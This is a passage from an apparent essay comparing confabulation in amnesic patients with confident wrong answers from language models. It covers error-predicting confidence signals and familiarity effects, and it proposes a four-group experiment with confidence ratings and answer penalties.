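Patients and models both give false answers fluently. This is their most obvious similarity but the least informative, because their true answers are fluent too. Saying that patients don't intend to deceive is informative, because they could have lied to hide their amnesia but apparently did not. Saying the same of models is less informative, because researchers disagree about whether models have intentions at all.

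Confidence that does not track truth is a better point of comparison, but patients and models may differ in degree. Gilboa's four confabulating patients were as confident when wrong as when right. Most of the models in the studies above had a signal that predicted their errors with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.9. The tests were too different for an exact comparison, and the patients' two-level scale may have been too coarse to record weak doubts. On present evidence, though, a typical model has more usable information about its errors than these patients showed.

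The models most resemble the patients when they repeat the same wrong answer. Probes and repeated questions often fail to reveal such errors, just as a patient's confidence may not reveal that a memory is false.

Familiarity can mislead both people and models. Healthy people felt that they knew the answers to sums whose numbers they had seen often, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong answer when asked to name a paper by a researcher whose name it recognised. The evidence for patients is less direct. A familiar routine may make a false account of yesterday feel right, but nobody has measured whether patients are more confident in such accounts when the routine feels more familiar.

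Patients and models also make similar errors when they rely on old information. Patient C gave a job from decades earlier as his recent one. A model may name an official who has left office since its training ended. But the model never received the newer information, whereas C had lived through the intervening years.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Patients fail most often on questions about particular events in their own lives. A model has no comparable past, so its best-documented failures concern public facts, missing details and false assumptions. Most patients declined every question about invented things, whereas nearly all the models tested on AA-Omniscience in November 2025 attempted most of its questions, even though they could not answer many of them correctly. This comparison is rough because the benchmark's questions, unlike those about invented things, had real answers.

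A deeper difference is that a language model has no earlier healthy state to compare it with. In Hirstein's definition, the patient "should" know that the claim is ill-grounded, meaning that a properly working brain would have rejected it, and the patient's abilities before the injury supply a standard. When Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed "Pickleball", it did what training on text rewards. Whether that was a malfunction depends on what its developers want it to do. They can set a standard for a chat assistant, but they have to choose how many right answers it should withhold to avoid one wrong answer.

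Hirstein's definition also requires belief. The retired psychiatrist who walked out of therapy to see her patients acted like someone who believed she still worked there. Whether a model believes anything is disputed. In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus argues that models lack intentions and "literally don't know the difference between truth and falsehood". The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a looser standard, under which people may attribute beliefs and desires to a system to predict its behaviour, whether or not it really has them.

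The looser standard is awkward to apply to DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes withdrew an answer and then bet that the same answer was right. Its behaviour supports attributing both doubt and belief. Marcus's claim is too strong if it means that models have no information about which of their answers are true. But a model can have that information without having beliefs, and researchers can measure whether the information affects its replies without deciding whether it has beliefs.

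Measurement is also far easier in models. Researchers infer a patient's warning signal from ratings, behaviour and the site of the injury, which may have damaged several systems at once. In a model, they can record the internal activity, strengthen or weaken part of it, and ask the same question again, which makes claims about causes easier to test. The results are still not evidence about patients, since a similar reply can come from a different mechanism.

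### A fair experiment

A fair comparison would require asking four groups the same questions under the same rules: confabulating patients, amnesic patients who do not confabulate, healthy people and language models. The models should include small ones with readable internal activity, such as Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest models would get too few questions wrong to show how they judge their errors.

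The test could have 100 general-knowledge questions, hard enough that each group gets about half right, and 40 that nobody could answer. Some of the 100 should be about facts that have changed, such as who holds an office. Half of the other 40 should be about invented things, and half about real but unmemorable details, like the job of Marilyn Monroe's father.

Every person and model would complete a forced round and a free round. In the forced round they would answer every question and rate the chance that each answer was right from 0 to 100, and in the free round they could decline to answer. A right answer would earn one point, and an error would lose zero, one or nine points, depending on the question, so the best report criteria would be 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The penalty should stay visible because amnesic patients may forget it. Half of the people should begin with the free round, since questions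 may seem more familiar the second time. Models should get each question in a new conversation.

The margin of error on the AUROC depends on the number of questions. If someone gets half of 100 questions right and has an AUROC of 0.70, the margin is about 0.10 either way. With 30 questions it is about 0.19, so a fairly good signal is hard to distinguish from a useless one. The 40 impossible questions would not count towards the AUROC, because no answer to them can be right, but they would show whether confidence falls when there is nothing to remember.

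Both confidence ratings and penalties for errors would be needed to distinguish a failure of monitoring from a failure of control. A patient who is 95 per cent sure of every answer, right or wrong, should keep answering even when an error loses nine points. Without the ratings, this patient would seem to be ignoring the penalty, but the fault would lie in monitoring, and control might be intact. If a patient rated an answer at 20 per cent and gave it despite the same penalty, control would have failed.

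The researchers would also have to check that confidence reflects more than the difficulty of the questions. *Towards a psychology of machines* reports that language models can predict how well people will remember sentences, so ratings may reflect a good deal about the material. A patient's ratings would be weak evidence of self-knowledge if they predicted the patient's errors no better than another person's ratings did. Kadavath's group compared two models in much the same way.

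A second stage could look for doubt that the ratings miss. In models, researchers could use probes to look for it, then strengthen the activity that favours declining to answer. In patients, they could measure sweating during the forced round. If a patient rated all answers as certain but sweated more when giving wrong ones, some warning would be present even though the rating didn't reflect it. If sweating didn't differ, the result would be harder to interpret, because the warning might take another form.

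The shared test would have to exclude questions about the patients' own lives, although these cause the most confabulation. The nearest substitute would be an invented biography, which patients could learn over several sessions and models through further training. The researchers would then change some of the facts, such as the person's job, and teach the new version to both groups. Finally, the researchers could test which patients and models give the old job as the current one, how confident they are in that answer, and whether a higher penalty makes them withhold it.
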